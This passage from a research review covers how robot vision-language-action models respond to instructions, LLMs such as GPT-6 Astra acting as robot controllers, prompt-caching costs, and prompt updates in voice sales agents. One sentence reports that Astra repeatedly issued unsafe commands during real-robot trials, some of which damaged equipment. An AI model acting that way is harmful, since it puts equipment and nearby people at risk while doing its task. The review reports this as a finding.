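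In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (October 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues tested instructions about how to move, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". They ran five VLAs in a simulator and collected 684 failed attempts. A separate model studied the video of each failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong. Each VLA then retried its failed attempts from the same starting positions under three conditions. The table shows the percentage of failures that turned into successes.

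| Second attempt | Three general VLAs | Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, new random numbers | 28.2 | 11.2 |
| Correction | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| Correction with its advice reversed | 11.8 | 3.4 |

The plain retry had an advantage, because the corrected attempts reused the random numbers that had led to the failure. Comparing the real corrections with the reversed ones is fairer, because both reused those numbers. None of the five models, including LangForce, showed a statistically clear difference between the two.

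Park and colleagues also compared each attempt under a correction such as "move left" with the attempt under the opposite correction, and counted how often the arm ended up further in the requested direction. The models scored about 53 per cent, where chance would give 50.

Wulff and Cangelosi looked inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for the effect of words. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with a broader term, reversing a direction, naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and deleting the instruction. They then ran each model with the altered instruction but restored the original internal signals at one layer. If this changed the predicted movement a lot, that layer carried information from the words.

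Removing the instruction had a large effect on both models, and reversing its directions had an even larger one. Using synonyms or naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. In GR00T, these two changes had about the same effect, though a model that matched the name against the picture should have responded to them very differently.

The results are more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi did most of the analysis with a fast approximation, then checked selected layers with an exact calculation. The correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T but 0.09 for π0.5, where they also gave opposite signs for the effect of reversed directions. The study did not run any robots, so it shows that words change the predicted movement but not that they change it correctly.

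### Instructions that call up a memorised movement

Chen, Hou and colleagues corrected the fault in LIBERO-PRO and retested the same two models. The table gives success rates for π0.5 in per cent, each from 500 runs.

| LIBERO tasks | Original | Reworded instruction | Objects swapped | New task requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
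| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

Rewording the instructions lowered the success rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so paraphrase sensitivity was very low. But the robot also often failed when the new words asked for something different, so this low sensitivity, normally a good sign in a controller, came with poor steerability. The new tasks were feasible, since a simple program that read the instruction and knew where the objects were completed 90 out of 100 attempts at the Object version.

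To see what the robot did when it failed, Chen, Hou and colleagues labelled 381 further runs of π0.5 with changed instructions or scenes. In 52 per cent, the arm repeated the task it had practised in that scene. In another 15 per cent, it carried out a different practised task, and in about 1 per cent it combined pieces of several. It did or nearly did what the change required in 27 per cent of runs, and only 4 per cent were aimless. GR00T followed the new requirement less often, in 14 per cent of runs.

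When the researchers changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the arm carried out another task it had practised, though the wrong one, in 21 of 30 runs. These runs are the best evidence that π0.5 responds to the words, because a robot that ignored language would have kept doing the original task.

The robot still uses its camera to guide its hand. In nine runs, a different object was placed 10 centimetres from the requested object's usual position. The arm adjusted its reach to the new position but took the wrong object every time. Chen, Hou and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects a familiar movement, and that the robot then uses vision to adapt that movement to the scene but not to check whether it is the right one.

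They also replaced the internal state that π0.5's action expert reads with one computed for another task. The arm finished closer to that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the unaltered runs, but it never completed the other task. The replacement state included the other task's picture as well as its words, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of language.

### Where the two accounts conflict

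Zhang and colleagues tested whether VLAs ignore instructions or use them to trigger memorised movements. Editing an instruction should have no effect in the first case, but in the second it should change the movement, often to the wrong one. They ran six VLAs on five of the Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed.

In one version of the experiment, the requested object and another object swapped places, and the instruction stayed the same. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. Both accounts predict the reach to the old position, because the scene and the instruction both point there.

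In the other version, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place for the scene's usual task, so the new words made little difference. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else.

Both accounts can therefore be true, either of different models or of one model in different scenes. In the runs that Chen, Hou and colleagues labelled, π0.5 switched to another practised task in 44 of 120 Goal runs but in only 2 of 72 Long runs, where it mostly carried on with the original task. Only Goal training forces the model to tell the sentences apart. But the two sets also involved different edits, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Object tests also show that π0.5 can respond to the words even where each scene has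 one usual task.

The earlier findings fit this account reasonably well. The VLA that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions shows that a model can do without words in practised scenes, even if models that receive instructions use them. When the instruction was a nonsense string, the scene may have determined the action because the string resembled no known instruction, though nobody has tested that explanation.

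Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much the instruction affects π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi found that most changes to the instruction barely altered the overall pattern of the model's internal signals, and they take this as support for earlier work that calls such policies effectively vision-only. Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction drew the arm towards particular places. Their evidence deserves more weight because it comes from where the arm went.

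Zhang and colleagues also found that π0.5 often locates the moved object without reaching for it. The instruction influences the arm's movement through the image, where the object's name draws attention to the matching part of the picture, and through a direct route to the action expert. With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs, by a stricter count than before. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked.

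They used this to correct the movement without retraining. At each refinement step, a program replaces v with

v + 5v_g − v_d,

where v_g is the contribution of the route through the image and v_d that of the direct route. On the Object tasks with moved targets, success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, while success on the original LIBERO tasks slipped from 96.7 to 95.2. The correction triples the number of times the action expert has to run. Strengthening the effect of the whole instruction instead, as an earlier method does, slightly *reduced* the average share of moved objects reached and cut success on the original tasks to 87.7 per cent. Emphasis doesn't help when the words themselves point to the wrong place.

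### Training on more kinds of command

If one usual task per scene causes the problem, more varied demonstrations should reduce it. Chen, Hou and colleagues tested this on a real arm with 400 demonstrations. When all 400 came from one layout of objects, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with the object in a new position. When they were spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30. It succeeded in 35 when each training update also paired two layouts that needed different movements for the same instruction.

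Varied training data helps a model only with the distinctions the data contains. In their simulated Spatial tasks, the new recordings varied the destination, but every instruction still mentioned the bowl. Before the extra training, π0.5 wrongly put the bowl at the original destination in 29 of 30 runs that requested a new one, and afterwards it did so in 3. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object.

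Park and colleagues found the same limit with instructions about how to move. They added 272,662 sentences to 43,771 existing recordings, describing how the arm moved in each part, and left the recordings themselves unchanged. After training on these sentences, the five VLAs moved in the requested direction about 84 per cent of the time, up from 53. But on average they completed no more tasks when a correction told them how to recover.

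Park and colleagues then built tasks that a robot can complete properly only by following the instruction. In one, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction gives the open side. Every arm that completed the task had passed over the barrier. In another, arms told to grasp the green or the orange end of the carrot chose the correct end no more often than chance. Most of the added sentences described directions, and very few named a part of an object.

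Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, therefore trained a VLA on several kinds of command at once:

- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- smaller steps, such as "reach for the carrot"
- movements, such as "move left"
- paths for the gripper, as a list of points in the camera image
- positions, such as "grasp the object at [x, y]"
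- combinations of these

Other models turned about 38,000 task descriptions into nearly 2 million commands for the same recordings. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues then asked a person to direct a real arm, with at least two seconds between commands. The arm completed nearly every task when the person could use every kind of command. Any single kind worked better than the ordinary task description, but none was best in every case. Commands that gave positions worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the robot didn't need to know their names.

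Movement commands worked best for tasks about spatial relations, although the robot didn't follow them literally. When told to move left, it moved towards an object on the left. This is useful when the person wants that object, but it shows that behavior learned in training still affects how the robot carries out a simple command.

### Changing the instruction halfway through

An operator may also change the instruction while the robot is moving. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) started the robot on one task, switched to the instruction for another at various moments, and recorded how often it completed the second task. They used the ten Goal tasks and repeated each combination ten times. All three VLAs completed over 90 per cent of the tasks from a normal start, but after a switch π0.5 succeeded 40 per cent of the time, MolmoAct 30 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT 25 per cent.

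Running every combination is expensive, so *ReSteer* also offers an estimate that doesn't require the robot to finish any tasks:

I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L).

For a given situation s, H(A | s) is the variety of actions the model outputs across all instructions, and H(A | s, L) is the variety under a single instruction. If the difference is near zero, the words have no influence in that situation and switching instructions can't succeed. The estimated difference correlated with the measured scores at 0.74 across models and above 0.9 among versions of π0.5. A high value doesn't prove that the model follows the instruction, because an instruction that sends the arm to a memorised but wrong place also changes the action.

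The repair focuses on situations where the estimate is low. A program picks similar moments in two tasks, such as the point just before a grasp, and generates a movement that connects them. The model then trains on these movements. In simulation, it also trains on its own successful switches, and the full method raised the average score by about 10 percentage points.

Chen, Tian and colleagues report that, in a real kitchen set-up, switching succeeded 73 per cent of the time after the repair. A version of π0.5 trained only on ordinary demonstrations of the same tasks switched successfully 33 per cent of the time, although it completed 90 per cent of the tasks when nobody interrupted. The five switches listed in the paper average 84 and 40 per cent, so the exact figures are uncertain, but success about doubled either way. Each of the five scores is a multiple of 20 per cent, which suggests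 very few attempts per switch.

### A slow model that instructs a fast one

A language model can replace the person who directed the arm in the Steerable Policies experiment. In this layered design, a large, slow model looks at the scene from time to time and updates the robot's prompt with a short command. A faster VLA turns the latest command into movement, which keeps the robot moving between updates. Li and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement with a conventional controller instead of a VLA, and AgileThinker divides the work in a similar way.

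Chen, Bhatia and colleagues trained a model to reason about the task and issue a new command every 5 steps. They also had Google's Gemini 3.0 choose a command every 20 steps. Its prompt included its earlier commands and images of what happened after them. Both methods outperformed an ordinary vision-language-action model (VLA).

In one run, the arm kept mistaking a vegetable for a hammer. Gemini identified the error and instructed the arm to move up and to the right, towards the hammer's handle. When the researchers limited Gemini to naming smaller steps, it could still spot such a mistake but could only repeat the instruction "reach for the hammer", and the arm made the same mistake again.

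Park and colleagues got worse results from a similar arrangement, in which a model with 8 billion parameters watched the robot and added instructions to the task description. When the model wrote only after noticing a failure, the three general VLAs' success rate fell from 69.4 to 68.2 per cent. When it wrote a new step at every check, the rate fell to 56.5 per cent. Some of its instructions may have been wrong, but much of the problem was that the fast layer had never learned to follow that kind of instruction. In a further comparison, constant instructions lowered the success rate by 13.1 percentage points for VLAs with ordinary training, but by only 2.0 for those trained on the detailed movement sentences.

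Retraining the fast model isn't the only option. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, left the VLA unchanged and trained a second model, with 4 billion parameters, to find wordings that work. It looks at the scene before each chunk and writes the instruction for it. They trained it as follows:

1. A vision-language model describes videos of the robot at work, step by step, and the rewording model learns to write similar descriptions.
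2. GPT-5.4 writes 16 variants of each sequence of instructions. The robot tries them, and the rewording model learns from those that raise success most.
3. A predictor learns to estimate, from the first image and the task, whether rewording will help. If its estimate is too low, the robot keeps the original instruction.

The first step alone helped in the training scenes but did harm in others, even though the descriptions were sensible. Pan and colleagues found something similar in video games, where instructions helped only after the slow model had tested its ideas and observed the fast model using them.

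Jeong and colleagues report that, after all three steps, their system improved on the unaided VLA by 24.7 per cent in simulation and 65.0 per cent on a real arm, in the scenes used for training. In simulation, rewording the instruction throughout the run succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for rewriting it once at the start. In one trial, a person took a green cube back out of its basket. The unaided VLA put the cube in the wrong basket, while the rewording model detected the change and wrote "Put the green block in the blue bin", which led the VLA to place it correctly.

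The predictor matters because some rewordings make the robot perform worse. Jeong and colleagues set its threshold by collecting cases in which rewording had done harm and choosing a value that only a tenth of them exceeded. In simulation, the robot then used the new wording in 9.3 per cent of harmful cases, down from 38.9 per cent. On the real arm, the share fell from 61.1 to 2.2 per cent. The one-in-ten limit is guaranteed only if new situations resemble those used to set the threshold.

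Rewording also takes time, because the second model has to write an instruction before the VLA can plan each chunk. The delay may not matter for sorting cubes on a table, but it could for catching a rolling object.

### Words or key presses for fine corrections

Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, argue that language is poorly suited to small corrections during a movement. A person can see that the gripper is too far to the left, but describing the error takes time and the robot may misinterpret the description. Full manual control avoids these problems but gives up the robot's learned skills. Their method, Token Steering, lets a person nudge the robot with six keys, one for each direction.

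It relies on how π0-FAST encodes movements as tokens. The first tokens in a chunk set the movement's overall path, and later ones add detail. When the user presses a key, a program converts the key's direction into the same kind of tokens and puts them at the start of the chunk. The VLA then generates the remaining tokens, so it still controls the grasp.

Chan and Kao tested this with blocks on four sides of a bowl and an instruction that didn't say which block to pick up. Inserting one token sent the arm to the intended block in 38 per cent of trials, and inserting two sent it there every time. Inserting more made the path less direct, because the VLA controlled less of the movement. In another test, π0-FAST picked up the wrong object every time when given either of two written requests. When the user steered it with key presses, it always picked up the right one, and the user supplied less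 than a quarter of the tokens.

Seven people then used the keys in two household tasks. The success rate rose from 10.0 to 72.5 per cent for putting a banana in a drawer and closing it, and from 16.7 to 93.8 per cent for swapping two objects. Both gains compare a robot with human help to a robot without it. Nobody gave the same corrections in words, so the study doesn't show that language would have done worse.

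Much of the coarseness that Chan and Kao attribute to language may come from the robot's training. The best evidence for this comes from the Steerable Policies experiment, although its paper appeared before Token Steering and doesn't address it. A person using only text completed nearly every task in that experiment, because the VLA had trained on commands about movements and positions. π0-FAST had no such training in Chan and Kao's tests.

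Their argument still has force where timing and precision matter. The person in the other experiment had to wait two seconds between commands. Some of the most useful commands contained image coordinates, which the person entered by clicking on a picture, so those commands were text only in form. Every VLA that Park and colleagues trained on movement sentences also failed at the invisible barrier. To settle the question, the same people would have to correct the same robot by both methods, using a VLA trained on movement commands.

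## A robot arm with the model inside the loop and outside it

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can direct a robot arm without the training on recorded demonstrations that VLAs need. However, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. An operator can keep such a model inside the control loop, where it picks every movement, or use it outside the loop to prepare a faster controller.

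### Three jobs for one model

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tried both arrangements on a two-armed robot. The test comes from Toloka, a company that sells data for AI development. It was small, with one robot in one laboratory and two sets of 20 fixed scenes. In the easier set, the robot had to put one object into one container. The harder set had three objects and two containers, and the instruction specified which object to pick up and where to put it.

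Astra did three different jobs:

- It wrote a conventional control program before the test. The program uses SAM 3, a model that finds objects in an image, then builds a three-dimensional scene and plans a path for the arm.
- It chose among ready-made movements on the basis of text descriptions.
- It steered the arm itself, working from camera images throughout the run.

The same low-level controller carried out the commands each time.

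On the easier test, the written program succeeded in 60 per cent of the scenes. Choosing among ready-made movements succeeded in 25 per cent, but Jev, the decision model from the video-game experiments, failed every time when it made the choices. On the harder test, the written program succeeded in 30 per cent of the scenes and direct steering in 90 per cent. Each episode of direct steering cost about $5.

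In the harder test, the program succeeded in 6 of 20 scenes and direct steering in 18. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these success rates are about 15 to 52 per cent and 70 to 97 per cent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck. But the result may not apply to other programs. Toropov estimates that building one this way takes one engineer a couple of evenings, and a program developed for longer might have covered more cases.

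Most of the program's failures came from cases nobody had planned for. It was good at identifying the right object, but it failed almost every time on less standard shapes such as clamps. Direct steering handled both parts of the task. A robot that chose an object and a container at random would succeed in only one scene in six, even if it never dropped anything.

The three jobs also differ in what an edited instruction can change. Suppose the operator adds "hold it by the handle". If the written program has no rule for handles, the new words have no effect until Astra rewrites the program. If Astra is choosing from a menu of movements, the words help only if one of those movements grasps handles. When Astra is steering, the words are in its prompt at the next decision and can change the next movement.

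### Programs that passed in simulation and failed on the robot

*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on harder tasks, using Astra in both conditions. In one condition, Astra wrote a program with the ASPIRE method, improved it in simulation, corrected it on the real robot and then froze it. In the other, Astra stayed in control during the run, so it could request new images, write short programs and change its plan. The table gives successes out of attempts.

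| Task | Frozen program, simulated | Frozen program, real robot | Astra in the loop, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs of parts | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The objects started in different places in each trial, and Jia and colleagues think the fixed programs could not adapt enough to these changes or to unexpected results. In one run with Astra in the loop, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. Astra then tilted the next pickup by 15 degrees, lowered the tube upright and withdrew the gripper to check that the tube stood.

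When a frozen program did work, it was faster and needed no further model calls. It completed the two-pair assembly in 2.9 minutes, while Astra in the loop took 9.2 minutes and cost $4.47. Preparing the program cost $18.90, so a reliable program would have paid for itself after about four runs. Preparing the pyramid program cost $78.13, about as much as seven pyramid runs with Astra in the loop.

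Code written in advance sometimes transfers better than this. The Decoder reports that a model with 7 billion parameters learned by trial and error in simulation using CaP-X, a framework for models that write robot code. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4 to 44 per cent in simulation and reached 76 per cent on a real arm. The model worked through programming commands instead of camera images, so the visual difference between simulation and reality hardly mattered.

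### How well direct steering works elsewhere

Toropov's 90 per cent success rate is believable because the tasks were simple. Jia and colleagues left ordinary pick-and-place tasks out of their study because they posed little challenge. Success rates in other studies vary widely by task.

*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 92.1 per cent of 800 simulated episodes that test memory, for example by having it follow an object after a container has covered it. But in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Astra averaged only 22.5 per cent over 42 simulated tasks. That was still better than all 40 specialised robot models on the public ranking, the best of which averaged 19.3 per cent. Astra averaged 4 per cent on the tasks that needed precision, and it never managed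 to insert tubes into a rack, which one specialised model did 59 per cent of the time.

Results on real robots are also mixed. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40 per cent success rate for Astra without any examples. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot trials early because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment.

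In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six tasks with real robot arms, allowing up to 40 actions per attempt. Their program limited how far an arm could move in one action. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, averaged a progress score of 48.4 per cent. Most attempts progressed steadily until they ran out of actions or ended in a mistake, such as knocking an object off the table, so allowing more actions would probably have raised the scores.

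These numbers may soon be out of date. Among the record-setting models released between July and October 2026, scores doubled about every 54 days, although four months is a short period to project a trend from.

### Adding text to the robot's prompt

Results conflict on whether adding text to the prompt helps a model control the arm. Zhang and colleagues repeated 340 of their simulated trials after adding one example of the task to the prompt, recorded with the objects in different places. The success rate fell from 22.9 to 17.9 per cent with an example made of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9 per cent with a written description. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the example into a scene where they didn't fit, but they did not test this.

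*RoboICL* (2026) found that Astra's average progress score on three real-robot tasks rose from 14.45 to 78.89 with three demonstrations in the prompt. The two studies differ in the number of examples, the tasks and how they score partial success, so both results could be right, and an operator can't assume that a relevant example will help.

Jedlicki and colleagues also tested Astra by having it choose a skill from a list and a point in the image. A planner that knew the exact position of every object then carried out the movement. With the benchmark's own prompts, Astra succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time. More frequent images and a corrected prompt together raised this to 92.3 per cent, about the same as with direct steering. The same changes raised the older GPT-4o's success rate only from 30.8 to 31.9 per cent.

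Choosing from a menu can therefore work well if the movements are reliable. Toropov's 25 per cent may be due more to his particular movements or descriptions than to the use of a menu.

### Working around the delay

In Toropov's test, direct steering required adjustments for Astra's delay. Jedlicki and colleagues measured an average of 18.3 seconds per call, and their simulator paused during each one. On a real robot, the simplest adjustment is to hold the arm in place until the next command arrives, which is usually harmless if nothing else in the scene moves. But Gemini 4 Argon was so slow that an arm sometimes overheated while holding a strained position, which ended the attempt.

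Another adjustment is to make fewer calls. In one 48.6-minute assembly run by Jia and colleagues, planning and reasoning took 68 per cent of the time, and the robot's actions took 24 per cent. They then let Astra submit a short series of measurements, arm movements and gripper commands in one call. A program carries these out in order and returns control to Astra if a measurement fails or the arm doesn't end up where it should.

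Together with a way to reuse position estimates, this cut the average time for the four-pair assembly from 37.2 to 7.6 minutes and the cost from $16.62 to $3.82. The faster version was no less successful, completing 24 of 25 attempts over five tasks. However, it relies on the program to recognise problems. An arm that smoothly carried the wrong object to the right place would pass both checks, and Astra would detect the mistake only after the series ended.

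An operator can also pay for faster service. In Leet and colleagues' tests, switching from ordinary service to the provider's fastest increased the number of task steps Astra completed per hour from 31.5 to 54.4, or 1.7 times as many, and increased the price per step from $1.67 to $4.51, or 2.7 times as much.

None of this is enough for a robot that has to keep its balance. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that legged robots need about 83 decisions a second, while models that answered without long reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4. The models mostly failed when they set the joints directly, even though the simulator paused for each answer. Several did better outside the loop, by writing a short program that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds.

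### What an hour of decisions costs

The cost of keeping a model in the loop follows from four numbers and the pace of decisions:

cost per hour = decisions per hour × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

Jedlicki and colleagues give Astra's prices in October 2026 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose each prompt has 4,500 tokens of standing instructions and 500 tokens of new readings, and each answer has 100 tokens. One decision then costs

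5,000 × $0.00001 + 100 × $0.00005 = $0.05 + $0.005 = $0.055.

The table gives the cost per hour at three speeds. The last column assumes that the provider reuses its processing of the standing instructions, as explained below.

| Pace | Decisions per hour | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two minutes | 30 | $1.65 | $0.44 |
| One a second | 3,600 | $198 | $52 |
| Ten a second | 36,000 | $1,980 | $522 |

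A greenhouse or a trading account could easily use the slowest rate. One decision a second costs $4,752 a day without caching, while a PID controller does the same job for almost nothing. Astra answers too slowly for ten decisions a second, so the price at that rate hardly matters. Overlapping the calls would produce ten answers a second, but each would be based on an old observation.

The example leaves out camera images and long reasoning, which would raise the cost; 1,000 reasoning tokens would add $0.05 to each decision. Jedlicki and colleagues paid about $0.04 per call even with caching, but only $0.39 per episode because each episode needed fewer than ten calls. At Toropov's $5 per episode, a robot that moved 100 objects a day, one per episode, would cost $500 a day in model calls.

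### Why the position of an edit affects the bill

Most of a control prompt is the same at every call. The model computes internal values for each token, which depend on that token and all the tokens before it. With prompt caching, the provider stores these values and reuses them when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. For Astra, storing the values costs $12.50 per million tokens, and reusing them costs $1 per million, a tenth of the ordinary input price.

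In the example, the 4,500 standing tokens then cost $0.0045 per call instead of $0.045, which cuts the cost of the whole decision by 74 per cent, from $0.055 to $0.0145. The first reuse of the stored text saves more than the extra charge for storing it. However, providers keep stored text only for a limited time. If it expires between calls, the storage charge applies every time, and a decision costs about $0.066, which is more than without caching.

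Each token's stored values depend on the text before it, so changing one word makes the values for everything after that word unusable. Editing the first sentence voids almost the whole cache, while editing the last sentence leaves most of it intact. A single edit costs only about five cents in this example.

Text that changes at every call is much more expensive. If a program puts the current time in the first line, it can never reuse the cached copy of the instructions that follow. At one decision a second, the bill would rise from $52 to about $239 an hour if the provider stored the text again each time. Moving the time to the end would avoid this, and OpenAI's guide advises putting changing text there. Jedlicki and colleagues' program added each new observation to the end of the conversation, and nearly all of its input tokens went through the cache.

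It is therefore cheaper to put a frequently edited instruction late in the prompt. The instruction may steer the model better elsewhere, so an operator who moves it to save money should test the model's behaviour again.

### Settings once, control every second

A model outside the loop needs to be called far less often. In the computing system that Li and colleagues presented in November 2026, the model reads a manager's instruction and a description of the current system, then produces settings for the controller. One setting determines how long before an expected burst of work the controller starts extra workers, which each take eight seconds to start.

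The model takes about 0.6 seconds per instruction when it processes them in batches, while the controller makes each decision in milliseconds. If the model made those decisions itself, once a second, it would need 86,400 calls a day instead of one for each new instruction or declared change. A slow answer delays the new settings, but the controller keeps working under the old ones.

The controller is also predictable, because it always takes the same action for the same state and settings. Each setting has only three to five permitted values. If the model writes anything else, the validator rejects the whole answer and the controller keeps the last accepted settings. A manager can check how the model interpreted the instruction before the new settings take effect.

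Engineers can try the settings in a simulator before using them. Li and colleagues score the performance of settings on a scale where 0 matches the best they found by search and 1 is no better than the defaults. Their trained model scored between 0.29 and 0.33. Starting from one version's answer, they ran sixty simulated trials of nearby settings and improved the score to 0.21.

Such tests are reliable only to the extent that the simulator matches the real equipment. Li and colleagues used the same simulator for testing and for the final results, so they could not measure how much performance would drop on real equipment. Jia and colleagues' frozen programs passed all 50 simulated trials of two tasks but succeeded in only 3 of 15 trials on the real robot.

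The design also handles new wording fairly well. When Li and colleagues reworded the instructions, the trained model's score worsened only to between 0.37 and 0.38, while that of a conventional parser, which matched the text against known sentences, worsened from 0.31 to 0.84. This robustness depended on training, since the same model scored 0.92 without it, barely better than the defaults. The model is very small, with 2 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues have not yet tested larger ones.

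The system mainly loses the ability to respond to something nobody anticipated. It can express seven kinds of requirement: deadlines, priorities, budgets, energy use, where work may run, data transfer and the share of tasks completed. It would have no setting for an instruction to keep one noisy machine idle during a ceremony. The validator doesn't solve this, because it accepts any permitted settings, including ones that leave out what the manager asked for.

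The model also does not run again by itself when the situation changes. In Li and colleagues' tests, prices differed by a factor of two to four between two situations, and the same instruction required different settings in each. If nobody declared such a change, the controller would keep using settings chosen for the old prices. A person or another program has to watch for these changes, and the time they take to notice one adds to the system's delay.

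## Live conversation: prompt edits in voice agents and public chatbots

A robot arm can hold its position while a model works out the next movement, but a person on the telephone soon notices silence. In spoken English, the gap between speakers' turns averages about 239 milliseconds, according to *Wait for It* (2026), a study of delays in virtual-reality agents.

### How long a caller will wait

What the caller notices is the time until the agent's first sound. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which deals with voice agents in health care, adds it up roughly as follows:

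time to first sound = detecting the end of speech + transcription + the model's first words + speech synthesis + playback.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, puts the first two parts at a combined 150 to 300 milliseconds and speech synthesis at 100 to 200. It sets a target of about 500 milliseconds for the model, for a total of 0.75 to 1 second before playback. The fixed delay of about a second that Sreenivasa measured would exceed the model's target.

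Answer length matters less for a voice agent than in a greenhouse, because the agent can start speaking before the model has finished writing. But a chain of thought or a call to a second model before the first word adds its full duration to the silence.

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds with characters in a virtual store, hotel and museum. Delays above 4 seconds made the experience worse, and earlier research cited in the paper found that pauses begin to feel unnatural after about 2 seconds. A thinking gesture with a spoken filler such as "Hmm, let's see..." made the wait seem shorter, while a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. The program picked the filler at random from six, so, like the default action in a video game,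 it could fill the gap without waiting for the model.

### Updating the prompt during a sales call

Many voice agents have to follow a fixed procedure as well as answer quickly. *Towards Reliable Instruction-Following in LLM Multi-Turn Workflows* (Wanjiku, Zhurba and Yifat, 2026), a white paper from the company AAI Labs, compared four ways to keep an agent to its procedure. Researchers played the customer in 216 scripted sales calls. The agent had to introduce itself, check that it was speaking to someone who could make the decision, ask about the customer's needs, make its pitch and arrange a meeting.

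- *Single prompt*: one system prompt contains the rules for the whole call.
- *Observer*: a second model checks the conversation after each turn, and a program adds a correction to the prompt if the agent has gone wrong.
- *Prompt updates*: a second model decides after each turn which stage the call has reached, and a program adds the instructions for that stage.
- *State machine*: a second model fills in a form about the call, such as whether the customer has agreed to a meeting. Fixed rules then choose the stage, and a program replaces the whole system prompt.

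The table gives the results for GPT-5.1, with six calls per design and prompt length. GPT-5.2 scored the transcripts, and a 1 means the agent followed the procedure perfectly. The short prompt has about 5,000 characters and the long one about 20,000. The last three columns are for the short prompt.

| Design | Score, short prompt | Score, long prompt | Step errors per call | Repeated questions per call | Average delay |
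|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.71 | 0.85 | 3.17 | 1.17 | not given |
| Observer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 3.50 | 2.17 | not given |
| Prompt updates | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.9 s |
| State machine | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.5 s |

With the short prompt, updating the instructions at each stage cut step errors by two-thirds and ended the repeated questions. A longer single prompt scored almost as well as the updates, but the agent still made 2.33 step errors per call, twice as many as with updates. Its most common mistake was skipping the introduction, which it did in 14 of 18 calls.

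The benefit of updates depended on the model. Averaged over three prompt lengths, they raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 0.60 to 0.86 and GPT-5.1's from 0.79 to 0.86, but Qwen-3.5-27B's only from 0.80 to 0.82. Wanjiku and colleagues conclude that the design matters more than the model, which fits the Llama result much better than the Qwen result.

All these comparisons are weaker because the single prompt and the observer handled spoken calls, while the other two designs ran as typed text. Misheard words and interruptions could explain part of the difference. Wanjiku and colleagues also think that most of the remaining step errors, one per call, were mistakes in the judging.

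They report no delay for the single prompt, so how much time the other designs add is unknown. The calls were typed, so the measured delays also exclude speech processing. Adding *HEART*'s figures for speech processing would bring the delay to about 3.1 to 3.4 seconds for prompt updates and about 5 seconds for the state machine. By the thresholds Maslych and colleagues report, callers would notice the delay with prompt updates and find the delay with the state machine hard to bear.

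For live calls, Wanjiku and colleagues recommend the single prompt or the observer. They recommend prompt updates only where a pause of up to about 3 seconds is acceptable. Their data give little support for the observer, which scored lower on average than the single prompt with all three models. Its corrections could arrive a turn late. This problem was worse with Llama, which ran through a slower service, and in some observer calls Llama asked the customer, "How can I help you today?"

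The two designs also make different mistakes. An agent with a single prompt tends to pitch too early. With the state machine, the second model sometimes failed to record that the customer had said goodbye, so the agent kept talking.

### Swapping the scenario

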